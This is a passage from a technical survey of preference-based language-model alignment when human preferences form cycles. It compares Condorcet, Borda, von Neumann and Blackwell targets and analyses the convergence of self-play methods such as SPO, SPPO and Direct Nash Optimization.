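Chawla and colleagues fitted a version with up to five types, each of which may sometimes choose at random. They applied it to their language-model data and to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The human answers split into three types. The largest (59% weight) protects children and pregnant women, the second (26%) protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women, and the third (15%) follows neither pattern.

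To check whether the extra types were just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the votes on a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, repeating this for each fifth. The mixture predicted the hidden votes at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most combinations of language model and task. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and for comparing the half-lives of isotopes. This test is more relevant than RewardBench because each hidden pair completes loops whose other pairs were used to fit the model. It doesn't show whether a mixture predicts better than vectors, since it compared the mixture only with models that have a single ranking.

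Mixtures can't represent every cycle. The probabilities in the running example add up to 2.1, but a mixture of consistent judges can reach at most 2. It can still come close. If about 23% of judges rank the answers ABC, 33% BCA and 43% CAB, the mixture gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.57 and 0.77. Each is about three percentage points too low, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit to equally frequent comparisons is off by 20 points on each.

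Pooled votes may also not be enough to identify the types. If half the judges rank the answers ABC and the other half CBA, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Recording who made each judgment, and having each person judge several pairs, makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

A developer who knows a user's type can give that user the answer that type ranks highest, but choosing one answer for everyone still requires handling the cycle in the pooled preferences.

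## Deciding what counts as best when every answer loses to another

Even with a model that predicts which answer wins each comparison, a developer still has to decide what a policy should aim for. When a Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the answer with the highest score is best under all the usual definitions. When preferences form a cycle, those definitions can give different results because each compares a policy with different rivals.

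### Majorities, averages and fixed opponents

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer head to head. The running example has none, but it would if we added an answer like D, which beats every answer in the cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, in their models of random rankings, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists approaches zero as the number of answers ranked by a fixed panel grows.

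The Borda winner is the answer with the highest average win rate. One always exists, though several answers may tie. In the example it is C, with 0.60. The Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner even with only a few voters. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) imagine five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red wins seven of its ten votes against the other colours, while blue wins only six, so red is the Borda winner.

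A developer can also fix an opponent and look for the policy that beats it most often. Munos and colleagues describe IPO in this way, as optimisation against a fixed opponent, with a KL penalty added. The Borda winner is the best response to an opponent that gives every answer equally often. Other opponents lead to other choices:

| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Best response |
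|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 47% | 47% | 57% | C |
| Always A | 50% | 30% | 80% | C |
| Always B | 70% | 50% | 40% | A |
| Always C | 20% | 60% | 50% | B |
| A 1/6, B 1/2, C 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Any |

Any answer can be the best response to some opponent, so this target is only as good as the choice of opponent. But no answer beats the policy in the last row, which is the von Neumann winner of the example.

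### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

A von Neumann winner wins at least half the time against every rival policy. To prove that one exists, let v be the best win rate that a policy can guarantee when its rival may respond to it:

v = max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference, so

v = min over π′ of max over π of P(π beats π′).

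Now replace P(π beats π′) with 1 − P(π′ beats π). Subtracting from one turns the inner maximum into a minimum and the outer minimum into a maximum:

v = 1 − (max over π′ of min over π of P(π′ beats π)).

The expression in brackets is the definition of v with the names of the two policies swapped, so v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2. Some policy reaches this maximum because the guaranteed win rate changes continuously with the policy's probabilities.

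The proof assumes that there are finitely many answers and that, for any two of them, the probability that the first beats the second and the probability that the second beats the first add up to one. It doesn't assume any kind of transitivity. A language model with a limit on answer length has finitely many possible answers, so a von Neumann winner exists for each prompt, although the theorem gives no practical way to find it.

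Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call this policy the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the two are the same when a tie counts as half a win. The result still holds if judges must pick an answer and those with no preference pick at random.

### The solution for three answers

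When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a von Neumann winner, which is a mixture of answers that no rival beats on average, must use all three. A mixture without A contains only B and C. If it includes any C, a rival that always answers B beats it. If it is entirely B, a rival that always answers A beats it. The same argument applies to leaving out B or C.

No single answer can have a positive margin over the winner. But the average of these margins, weighted by the winner's own probabilities, is its margin against itself, which is zero. All three margins must therefore be exactly zero:

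- For a rival that answers A: c · π(C) = a · π(B)
- For a rival that answers B: a · π(A) = b · π(C)
- For a rival that answers C: b · π(B) = c · π(A)

The only solution gives each answer a weight proportional to the margin between the other two:

π(A) : π(B) : π(C) = b : c : a.

In the example, these margins are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so the winner answers A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/3.

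B ties with A for the lowest Borda score but has the largest share because C beats A by a wide margin and only B beats C. A rival that always answers C gains 0.3 each time the policy answers A and loses 0.1 each time the policy answers B, so the policy needs three Bs for every A to break even.

The value of the von Neumann winner's guarantee depends on whether a rival can adapt. It guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against any rival, while always answering C guarantees only 40%. But in a cycle of three answers, the von Neumann winner also gets exactly 50% against every weaker policy, including always answering C. Always answering C wins 57% of the time against a policy that gives each answer equally often.

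A company whose chatbot competes with others may value the guarantee, because competitors can study its answers and train their own chatbots to beat them. But a person who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only one answer, and nobody picks a rival answer to beat it. In that case, C's better record against the alternatives seems to matter more than B's usefulness against C.

Another odd consequence of the formula is that an answer's weight can fall when more judges prefer it. Suppose C comes to beat A with probability 0.9 rather than 0.8, and the other probabilities stay the same. The weights become 1/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 2/7 for C, so C's weight falls from 33% to 29%.

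### How small changes affect the choice

Munos and colleagues defend the von Neumann winner with an example of three answers, X, Y and Z, and three types of judge. Each type cares about only one pair of answers and chooses at random on the other two pairs. Type 1 always prefers Y to X, type 2 always prefers X to Z, and type 3 always prefers Z to Y. The types make up 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2 of the population, where ε is small.

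A policy that maximises a fitted reward always answers X when ε is slightly above zero, because X then has the highest Borda score, and always answers Y when ε is slightly below zero. The von Neumann winner hardly changes between the two cases, since it gives X and Y probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and Z probability 1/3 − ε. Munos and colleagues consider this near-even mixture a better match for a population with such diverse preferences.

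The contrast is weaker in practice, because the jump occurs only without a KL penalty. Suppose ε is 0.01, judges compare all pairs equally often, and the reference policy gives each answer equally often. With β = 0.1, the reward-based policy gives X about 37% of the time, Y 30% and Z 33%. If ε changes to −0.01, the shares of X and Y swap.

The von Neumann winner can also change abruptly. In the running example, as B's margin over C shrinks towards zero, the winner's probabilities approach 0 for A, 60% for B and 40% for C. Once the margin turns negative, C beats both other answers and the winner puts all its probability on C, so a tiny change in one preference drops B from about 60% to 0. The winner changes smoothly only as long as no majority preference reverses.

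### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer. The Smith set extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to cases where none exists. It is the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two answers tie, a von Neumann winner gives only answers from the Smith set.

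To prove this, suppose a policy π sometimes gives an answer from outside the set. Compare it with a rival policy that gives only π's answers from inside the set, in the same proportions. The two are equally likely to win when π answers from inside the set, and the rival wins more than half the time when π answers from outside it. The rival therefore beats π overall, so π is not a von Neumann winner. If π never answers from inside the set, the rival can be a policy that always gives one answer from the set.

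A von Neumann winner need not include every answer in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in a cycle. The only von Neumann winner assigns probability 1/3 to each of three answers and zero to the fourth, which beats one of the three but loses to the other two.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much these properties depend on using win probabilities as the payoff. They replace each probability t with Ψ(t), where Ψ is some function. The game always picks the Condorcet winner, where there is one, exactly when

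Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

To keep the policy inside the Smith set, a function that is continuous at 1/2 must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that one side's gain equals the other's loss. Log odds meet both conditions. In the running example they give A 15%, B 53% and C 32%, close to the original solution. A payoff that counts only which answer has the majority also keeps the policy inside the Smith set, but gives each answer a third. Choosing among these payoffs changes how the policy divides its probability within a cycle, but doesn't give any to an answer that loses to every member of the cycle.

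The additional condition fails when a preference model takes both answers as input together and its probabilities for the two orders don't add up to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use have this problem, and that a policy trained on them may produce answers outside the Smith set. Averaging over both orders restores the condition.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two targets by asking a language model with about two billion parameters for a favourite colour and training it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the five people described above, the model trained with standard RLHF answered red almost every time, while the one trained with a self-play method that aims for the von Neumann winner answered blue. With Condorcet's three voters, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, which had no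 more support than the others. The results match the theory, but they provide little evidence about open-ended text because the task had one prompt and only three one-word answers.

### Why the winner does not match population shares

The probabilities in a mixed policy generally don't match the share of judges who favour each answer. Suppose 45% of judges rank the answers ABC, 30% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CAB. The margins above one half are 0.2 for A over B, 0.25 for B over C and 0.05 for C over A. The von Neumann winner therefore gives answer A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. It gives C four times as often as B, although more judges rank B first.

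The mismatch is larger when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of judges prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the von Neumann winner never gives the second. Shi and colleagues consider an alternative target, preference matching, which would give these answers 51% and 49% of the time. When there are more than two answers and preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the matching policy gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score.

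They prove that no game has the matching policy as its only solution for every possible target if its payoffs meet three practical conditions. The payoff for two different answers must be a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities, the payoff for two identical answers must be a constant, and neither the function nor the constant may depend on the number of answers. A suitable game does exist if the payoffs may depend on the number of answers, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

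The theorem covers only games without a KL penalty. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) show that when a Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and the payoff is the log odds, the penalised game has the same solution as penalised reward maximisation. If the reference policy gives all answers equally often and the penalty has strength 1, this solution is the matching policy. A penalised game can therefore produce population shares, but a developer would not get them in practice because real reference policies are far from uniform.

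### Objections to the von Neumann winner

A policy that randomises can give two people different answers to the same question. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this undesirable where consistency and reliability matter. Defenders can reply that the winner mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others, and that language models usually sample their answers anyway. Liu and colleagues see the mixture as an advantage, because always giving one answer can suppress a minority's preferences.

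That advantage is limited. Randomising sometimes gives people with minority tastes the answer they want, but only by chance, because it doesn't choose answers to suit each person. In the running example, the winner answers A one time in six, and whenever it does, 80% of judges would have preferred C.

A more serious objection is that the winner doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. In the colour example, blue beats red by three votes to two, but the two people who prefer red rank blue last, while nobody ranks red last. If those two dislike blue intensely, red may be the better choice. Changing the payoff function doesn't help, because blue still wins under every function that meets the conditions of Shi and colleagues.

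Borda scores don't measure strength of feeling either, since they too only count wins. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured how much average benefit training can lose. They prove that the loss ratio for Nash-based training grows at worst in proportion to how sharply judges distinguish between answers. No method can do substantially better in the worst case, and reward-based training with a KL penalty can do exponentially worse. This guarantee limits the loss but doesn't answer the objection when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else. A developer who expects such cases needs to collect ratings of importance or stakes as well as comparisons.

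The von Neumann winner also depends on which answers are available, though less than the Borda winner does. Suppose the running example gains an answer E that loses to A 99% of the time, to B 60% and to C 55%. A's Borda score rises to 0.63, ahead of C's 0.58, so A becomes the Borda winner just because it beats a bad answer by a wide margin. The von Neumann winner gives E zero probability and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. If the model instead writes three versions of B that judges like equally, those versions split B's probability of one half, and A and C again keep theirs.

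Removing an answer that the winning policy uses can change the policy completely. Without A, only B and C remain, and because B beats C, the policy always answers B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that irrelevant alternatives did not affect their self-play model, but they tested this by removing green, a colour the winning policy never used. In a cycle, every answer is relevant to the choice between the others. A language model that never produces A during training may therefore settle on B without any sign that A is missing.

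### Answering first and letting a rival reply

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomisation with a game in which a leader gives an answer and a follower then tries to beat it. The follower sees the answer before replying, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. Without KL penalties, the leader's best choice is the single answer with the lowest exploitability, which is C in the running example. The follower replies to C with B, to B with A, and to A with C.

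This game always has a solution in which both sides give definite answers. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when each side has a penalty and the reference policy can produce every answer. Their guarantee for computing it covers the average of the policies during training but not the last one.

An unpenalised leader will choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, but otherwise it can choose an answer from outside the Smith set. If we add an answer F to the running example that loses to each of A, B and C 52% of the time, F's worst win rate is 48%, better than C's 40%. The leader therefore answers F even though every other answer beats it, while the von Neumann winner never gives F.

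The follower may be more useful than the leader. Suppose Condorcet's three types of voter are equally common, and a user whose favourite is A can keep asking for another answer. Independent draws from the von Neumann winner include A within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. The leader and follower reach A within two tries 67% of the time and always within three, because the follower goes through every answer in the cycle before repeating one.

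In an experiment with a small Qwen model, Pásztor and colleagues found that a preference model rated the leader's answers about as highly as those of a policy trained towards the penalised winner. It preferred the follower's answers to the leader's 60.5% of the time. The follower starts from a first draft, so this comparison shows the value of learning to revise rather than that one target is better. But with an eight-billion-parameter model, the follower scored lower than the leader on a test of following precise instructions, at 62% against 72%.

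### Several criteria at once

A developer may want a policy that performs well whether a judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity or brevity. The Blackwell winner, which Bhatia and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a policy that does as well as possible against the worst combination of rival and criterion. But with more than one criterion, the minimax theorem no longer applies, and there may be no policy that wins at least half the time against every rival on every criterion.

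Suppose answer X always beats Y on accuracy, and Y always beats X on brevity. A learner whose policy gives each answer half the time faces a rival that always answers X and a judge who considers only accuracy. The learner draws when it answers X and loses when it answers Y, so its win rate is 25%, counting a draw as half a win. Any other mixture does worse on one of the criteria. If the rival must choose its policy first, the learner can copy it and get a 50% win rate on both criteria. The order of moves therefore changes the result from 25% to 50%, which the minimax theorem rules out when there is a single criterion. The theorem does not apply here because it requires a payoff that is an average over the rival's answers. The win rate on the worst criterion is not such an average, since a different mix of answers can make a different criterion the worst.

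Self-play methods for one criterion rely on the order of moves making no difference. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues propose a target that does not need this, the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. For one prompt, it is the policy π that solves

max over π of min over k and π′ of [ Pₖ(π beats π′) + β · KL(π′, μ) ],

where Pₖ is the preference function for criterion k. The penalty makes it costly for the rival to move away from the reference policy μ. For any given π and k, the strongest rival then has an explicit formula:

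π′(y′) is proportional to μ(y′) · e^(−Pₖ(π beats y′) / β).

The developer can use this formula for each criterion, find the worst one, and improve π against it, without training a second policy. The remaining problem is concave, so any local optimum is also a global one. Zhang and colleagues prove performance guarantees for their algorithm, PROSPER.

The size of β determines which rivals the target protects against. With a large β, the policy is protected only against rivals that resemble the reference model. With one criterion and a very large β, the rival stays at μ and the target becomes the best response to that fixed opponent, as in IPO without its penalty. As β shrinks to zero, the target approaches the von Neumann winner.

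### A chain of improvements

Koriyama and Liang argue that planning for the worst rival may be too pessimistic a way to train a language model. They start instead from how someone might improve a draft. Given a current answer x, draw a new answer y with probability proportional to

μ(y) · e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is large when people prefer y to x. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each answer depends only on the one before. In the long run, the chain gives each answer a fixed share of the time, and these shares are the target.

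In the running example, with log odds for U and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, the chain moves from A to C in 74% of steps that start at A. From C it moves to B 55% of the time, and from B to A 58% of the time. In the long run, it spends about 28% of its time on A, 32% on B and 40% on C. C has the largest share and is also the Borda winner, but A and B still have substantial shares.

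Koriyama and Liang prove that the distribution of the chain's answers approaches these shares geometrically, meaning that each step shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed factor. The factor depends on how far U is from a sum of two functions, one of x alone and one of y alone. In the example, that distance is 0.88, the size of the cyclic part of the log odds, and each step removes at least 17% of the remaining error.

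The guarantee is much weaker when a developer gives preferences more weight relative to the reference policy. Multiplying U by ten, which corresponds to lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.1, reduces the guaranteed improvement to about two parts in a hundred million per step. The chain then almost always moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, and spends about a third of its time on each answer.

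When the cyclic part is small, the choice of target hardly matters. Koriyama and Liang prove that the Markov chain and the penalised game then have nearly the same solution, which is close to that of a reward model. The first step of either method gives approximately the reward-based policy, where each answer's reward is its average U against the reference policy. The second step adds the main correction for cycles, and later steps change little. Two rounds of training may therefore give most of the benefit of either method when cycles are weak.

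### When the preferences themselves are uncertain

All of these targets assume that the developer knows the preference matrix. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) warn of a "fragile consensus", in which a policy relies on margins so slim that a small estimation error would reverse them. B's narrow margin over C is an example, since the von Neumann winner drops B entirely if that margin turns negative.

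Their solution lets the opponent choose both the rival policy and the preference matrix. The matrix must stay within a distance ρ of the estimated one, measured as the sum of the KL divergences over all pairs. In the running example, a ρ of 0.02 is enough to turn B's lead over C into a tie. Other matrices within that distance lower the original winner's guaranteed win rate from 50% to about 45%. A robust policy maximises this guaranteed win rate, apart from the usual KL penalties. The guarantee holds for the true preferences if they lie within ρ of the estimated matrix.

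Such a policy is difficult to compute because the opponent's two choices interact. The damage from changing the matrix depends on which answers the rival gives, and the best rival depends on the matrix. Ahmed and colleagues point out that when both choices are treated as a single opponent's move, the minimax theorem no longer applies and the unique equilibrium of the ordinary penalised game is lost. Even for a fixed policy, finding the worst matrix can involve minimising a concave function, for which no efficient general method is known.

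They therefore solve a substitute game that penalizes the opponent for moving the matrix instead of strictly limiting the movement. The substitute's value never exceeds the robust value, apart from a small adjustment that keeps probabilities away from zero and one. Under their conditions, it falls short by at most ρ times the lowest penalty rate allowed. But those conditions require that rate to be at least 1/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty, so the bound on the shortfall can't be smaller than ρ/(4τ). For ρ = 0.02, this is 0.05 when τ is 0.1, but 0.5 when τ is 0.01, which is too large to be useful for a win rate. An additional condition removes the shortfall.

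Ahmed and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy in the substitute game shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. In their small tabular tests, the robust policy had a better worst case than a standard method on every prompt.

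## Self-play whose average converges while the policy circles

Suppose a developer knows the preference function exactly and wants to find the von Neumann winner. For three answers in a cycle, the developer can compute it directly from the margins. But a language model has too many possible answers to write out the preference matrix, so the developer needs a procedure that starts from some policy and improves it in steps.

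### Multiplicative weights

The classic procedure, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997 under the name Hedge, is the multiplicative-weights update. In each round t, it multiplies every answer's probability by a factor that grows with the answer's win rate against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · e^(η · P(y beats π_t)) / Z_t.

The positive number η is the step size, and Z_t makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the running example, A and B each win 46.7% of the time against a uniform policy, and C wins 56.7%. With η = 5, C's weight grows by a factor of e^(0.5), about 1.65, relative to the others, so the next policy outputs C 45% of the time and A and B 27% each.

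If training starts from the uniform policy, the factors from the first t rounds multiply to make each answer's probability proportional to e^(η · t · w), where w is the answer's win rate against the mixture of the t policies so far. The update is therefore a softened form of fictitious play. It gives the most probability to the best responses to the mixture, but doesn't put all of it on one answer.

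### Why one copy is enough

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a preference game needs only one policy, whereas textbook methods for two-player games train two against each other. Suppose two copies start with the same policy, and each updates against the other. Their win rates come from the same preference function, so each answer has the same win rate for either copy. Both copies therefore make the same update and stay identical in every round, provided they share any random numbers the learning algorithm uses. Since the second copy is always identical to the first, the developer can train a single policy against itself.

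This halves the memory needed for models and avoids adversarial training, which Swamy and colleagues describe as notoriously unstable with neural networks. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several answers from the current policy, compares them, and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward. The reward changes every round because the opponent does. An answer can be scored only against other answers, so training needs at least two samples per prompt.

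### From regret to the average policy

The guarantee concerns the mixture of all T policies, written π̄. Pick any rival answer z. Its regret is how much more it would have won than the learner did over the T rounds. In self-play the learner wins exactly half the time, because it plays against itself. The regret is therefore

sum over t of [ P(z beats π_t) − 1/2 ] = T · [ P(z beats π̄) − 1/2 ].

Divided by T, the largest regret over all z is exactly the exploitability of the mixture. Swamy and colleagues use this link to cover any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero. For multiplicative weights, a short calculation bounds the regret:

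1. Taking logarithms of the update gives log π_{t+1}(z) − log π_t(z) = η · P(z beats π_t) − log Z_t.
2. Z_t is the average of e^(η · P(y beats π_t)) when y comes from π_t. The win rates in the exponent lie between 0 and 1 and average one half. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, then gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8.
3. In each round, log π_t(z) therefore rises by at least η · [ P(z beats π_t) − 1/2 ] − η²/8.
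4. Over all T rounds, it can rise by at most log K, since z starts with probability 1/K and cannot exceed 1. Here K is the number of answers.
5. Combining the last two steps and dividing by ηT gives P(z beats π̄) − 1/2 ≤ (log K)/(ηT) + η/8.

An answer that kept beating the learner would keep gaining probability, and there is only so much probability to gain. The best step size is η = √(8 log K / T), which makes the two terms equal:

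exploitability(π̄) ≤ √( log K / (2T) ).

For three answers and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes log 3 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 5,500 rounds, with a step of 0.04. If the answers are instead all texts of 100 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model writes) from a vocabulary of 100,000, K is 10^500, log K is about 1,151, and the bound rises to about 5.8 million rounds. That increase is modest given the number of texts, but each round would be a full update of a language model.

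A language model doesn't start from the uniform policy, so the same proof has log(1/π₁(z)) in place of log K, where π₁(z) is the starting model's probability of the rival text z. If the starting model gives each token of a 100-token rival a probability of one half, this term is about 69, and some 350,000 rounds are enough against that rival. Rivals that are less likely under the starting model take more rounds, so a guarantee against every text depends on the least likely one.

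### Why the current policy circles

The bound covers only the mixture. To see what the current policy does, take a game like the running example, where the von Neumann winner π* gives every answer some probability. Every answer then wins exactly half the time against π*, so π* also wins exactly half the time against any policy. Averaging step 1 over answers drawn from π* gives

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π*, π_t) = log Z_t − η/2 ≥ 0.

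The inequality holds by Jensen's inequality, because the average of e^x is at least e raised to the average of x, and the average of x here is η/2. The KL divergence from the winner to the current policy never falls. It stays the same only if all the answers have the same win rate against the current policy, which means the policy is already a von Neumann winner. From any other start that gives every answer some probability, the current policy never converges to the winner, however small the step.

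These are selected rounds of the running example with η = 5. That step size is far too large for the guarantee to apply, but it makes the motion visible within 20 rounds. The winner gives A 17% of the time, B 50% and C 33%.

| Round | A | B | C | Exploitability, current policy | Exploitability, mixture so far | KL(π*, π_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.09 |
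| 4 | 9% | 27% | 64% | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1% | 64% | 35% | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 7% | 85% | 8% | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.36 |
| 17 | 73% | 15% | 13% | 0.203 | 0.016 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 11% | 3% | 86% | 0.063 | 0.022 | 1.19 |

C becomes common first because it has the best record against the uniform policy. B then gains because it beats C. A gains next by beating B, and then C gains again by beating A. With each cycle, the policy gets closer to giving a single answer. The mixture does much better because policies on opposite sides of the circle offset each other.

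With the step size of 0.04 required for the guarantee, the policy moves slowly and drifts outward only slightly. In 5,500 rounds it circles about three times and ends a little farther from the winner than it began. By then the mixture's exploitability is below 0.004, which is better than the guaranteed 0.01.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift disappears and the policy circles forever. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove a general version of this for zero-sum games. Under a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This does not guarantee the same for self-play, because two players who start with identical policies are a vanishingly rare case among all possible starts. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*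 (2019) studies skew-symmetric games with a single population, which correspond to self-play. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies updates that involve chance. It uses the KL divergence from an equilibrium that mixes all the answers to show that policies drift towards the boundary, where some answers have almost no probability.

Swamy and colleagues saw a policy literally circle when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cyclic preference. Each final position loses to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions farther from the centre win. By symmetry, the winner should spread its final positions evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's final position instead kept moving around a circle, and only the average over training covered all directions.

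The policy circles only when the preferences contain a cycle. If one answer beats all the others, it wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes gives something else, so the divergence can fall. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate when the best policy beats every other by at least Δ and no two of the others differ by more than Δ. The mixture's error then shrinks roughly like K/(ΔT) rather than 1/√T, and their proof shows that the losing policies also fade from the current distribution. But the bound grows in proportion to K, so it is useless for 10^500 texts.

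### Fitting the update with a neural network

A developer can't multiply the probability of every text separately. The language-model methods instead train the network so that its probabilities change as the formula requires. In logarithms, the required change is

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z_t.

The win rate is easy to estimate from a few sampled answers, but log Z_t is harder to estimate because it involves an average over all answers. The methods differ mainly in how they handle log Z_t.

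*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a constant. The paper abbreviates its method to SPPO because the full name is the same as SPO's. For each sampled answer, SPPO minimises the squared difference between the left side of the equation and η · ( P(y beats π_t) − 1/2 ). An answer should gain probability if it wins more than half the time and lose probability if it wins less.

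The constant η/2 is close to log Z_t when η is small. By Jensen's and Hoeffding's inequalities (step 2 of the proof), log Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so with a step of η = 0.04 the error is at most 0.0002. But Wu and colleagues used η = 1,000 in their experiments. They calculate that if the answers have a strict ranking, log Z_t is then close to η rather than η/2. In that case the exact update would raise the probability of only those answers that win more than about 99% of the time, while SPPO's target raises that of every answer that wins more than half the time.

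Their theorem covers the version with the exact log Z_t and assumes that the network can represent each update perfectly and that training finds it. The duality gap of the mixture then shrinks like 1/√T, as in the derivation above. The proof uses a step size proportional to the largest value of |log π₁(y)|, which it treats as a constant. For the 100-token texts, starting from the uniform policy, that choice would require about 800 million rounds. A step size proportional to the square root of that value brings the number back to millions.

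Direct Nash Optimization avoids log Z_t by comparing two answers at a time. Z_t is the same for both, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, define a target and a prediction for each pair:

- Target: σ( P(y₁ beats π_t) − P(y₂ beats π_t) )
- Prediction: σ( (1/η) · [ log( π(y₁)/π_t(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/π_t(y₂) ) ] )

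Training minimises the cross-entropy between them, the same kind of loss that fits a Bradley-Terry model, but the target uses win rates against the current policy and so allows for cycles. *REBEL* (2024) also fits differences in win rates, but with a squared loss.

Wu and colleagues object that a loss on pairs controls only the gap between two answers, so the probability of the better one may not rise. This can matter when there are only one or two pairs per prompt. It would not matter if training fitted every pair exactly, because the gaps would then determine the whole policy, given that the probabilities add up to one.

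Rosset and colleagues go further than Wu and colleagues by bounding the error of a single update. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. With N training pairs, the average squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update is at most of order

C · R² · log( |Π| / δ ) / N.

Here |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, R limits how far log probabilities can move, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The coefficient C is small when the training pairs cover the answers on which the learned policy and the exact update might disagree. Sampling pairs from the current policy helps keep C small. The theorem also assumes the network can represent the exact update.

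A bound on each update does not by itself bound the error of the mixture. Rosset and colleagues expect the update errors to add to the guarantee of Swamy and colleagues, but they don't prove it. The errors may not add this way, because the regret proof tracks the logarithm of a single answer's probability, and a small total variation distance allows a rare answer's probability to shrink by a large factor. If that answer is the one that beats the current policy, later rounds have to raise its probability again from near zero.

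### Each policy beats the last

Rosset and colleagues offer another guarantee, which does concern individual policies. The exact update is the policy π that maximises

P(π beats π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t).

Keeping π_t unchanged would score 1/2, so the maximum is at least 1/2. The new policy therefore beats the old one with probability at least 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1}, π_t). Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement and use it to argue that a developer needs neither the mixture nor many rounds.

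With cyclic preferences, beating the previous policy is weak evidence of progress. In the table, each policy beats the one before it, so a developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would see eleven improvements in a row. Yet the uniform policy from round 1 beats the policy from round 12 52.5% of the time. Repeated wins over the previous policy are stronger evidence when the preferences have a clear ranking, because then a chain of wins can't lead back to its start.

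### The cost of the mixture

Deploying the mixture instead of the last policy would require storing a copy of the model from every round. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 5,500 copies would take 77 terabytes and 5.8 million copies about 80 petabytes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, therefore require that the last policy converge. SPPO does not guarantee this. Rosset and colleagues themselves call deploying the mixture unrealistic.

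To save space, a developer could keep only some of the copies or train a new model to imitate the mixture. Keeping only some should work well when the policy moves slowly, but both methods add an error that the theorem doesn't cover.

In practice, developers keep one checkpoint. The theoretical versions of SPO and Direct Nash Optimization return the mixture, while the practical versions return whichever policy does best on validation data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which re-implements Direct Nash Optimization, states that the guarantees do not apply to a single selected checkpoint. Validation can restore them only if it measures exploitability, which would require searching for the checkpoint's strongest rival rather than measuring its win rate against one fixed opponent.

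The number of rounds, three in Wu and colleagues' training, is just as far from what the theory requires. With T = 3, the bound on the mixture's exploitability is 0.43 for three answers and about 14 for the 100-token texts, while no policy's exploitability can exceed 0.5. Any improvement during these rounds must therefore come from something other than convergence to the von Neumann winner. Changes to the update, such as a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, can make the last policy converge, but three rounds are still too few.

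## Making the final policy converge

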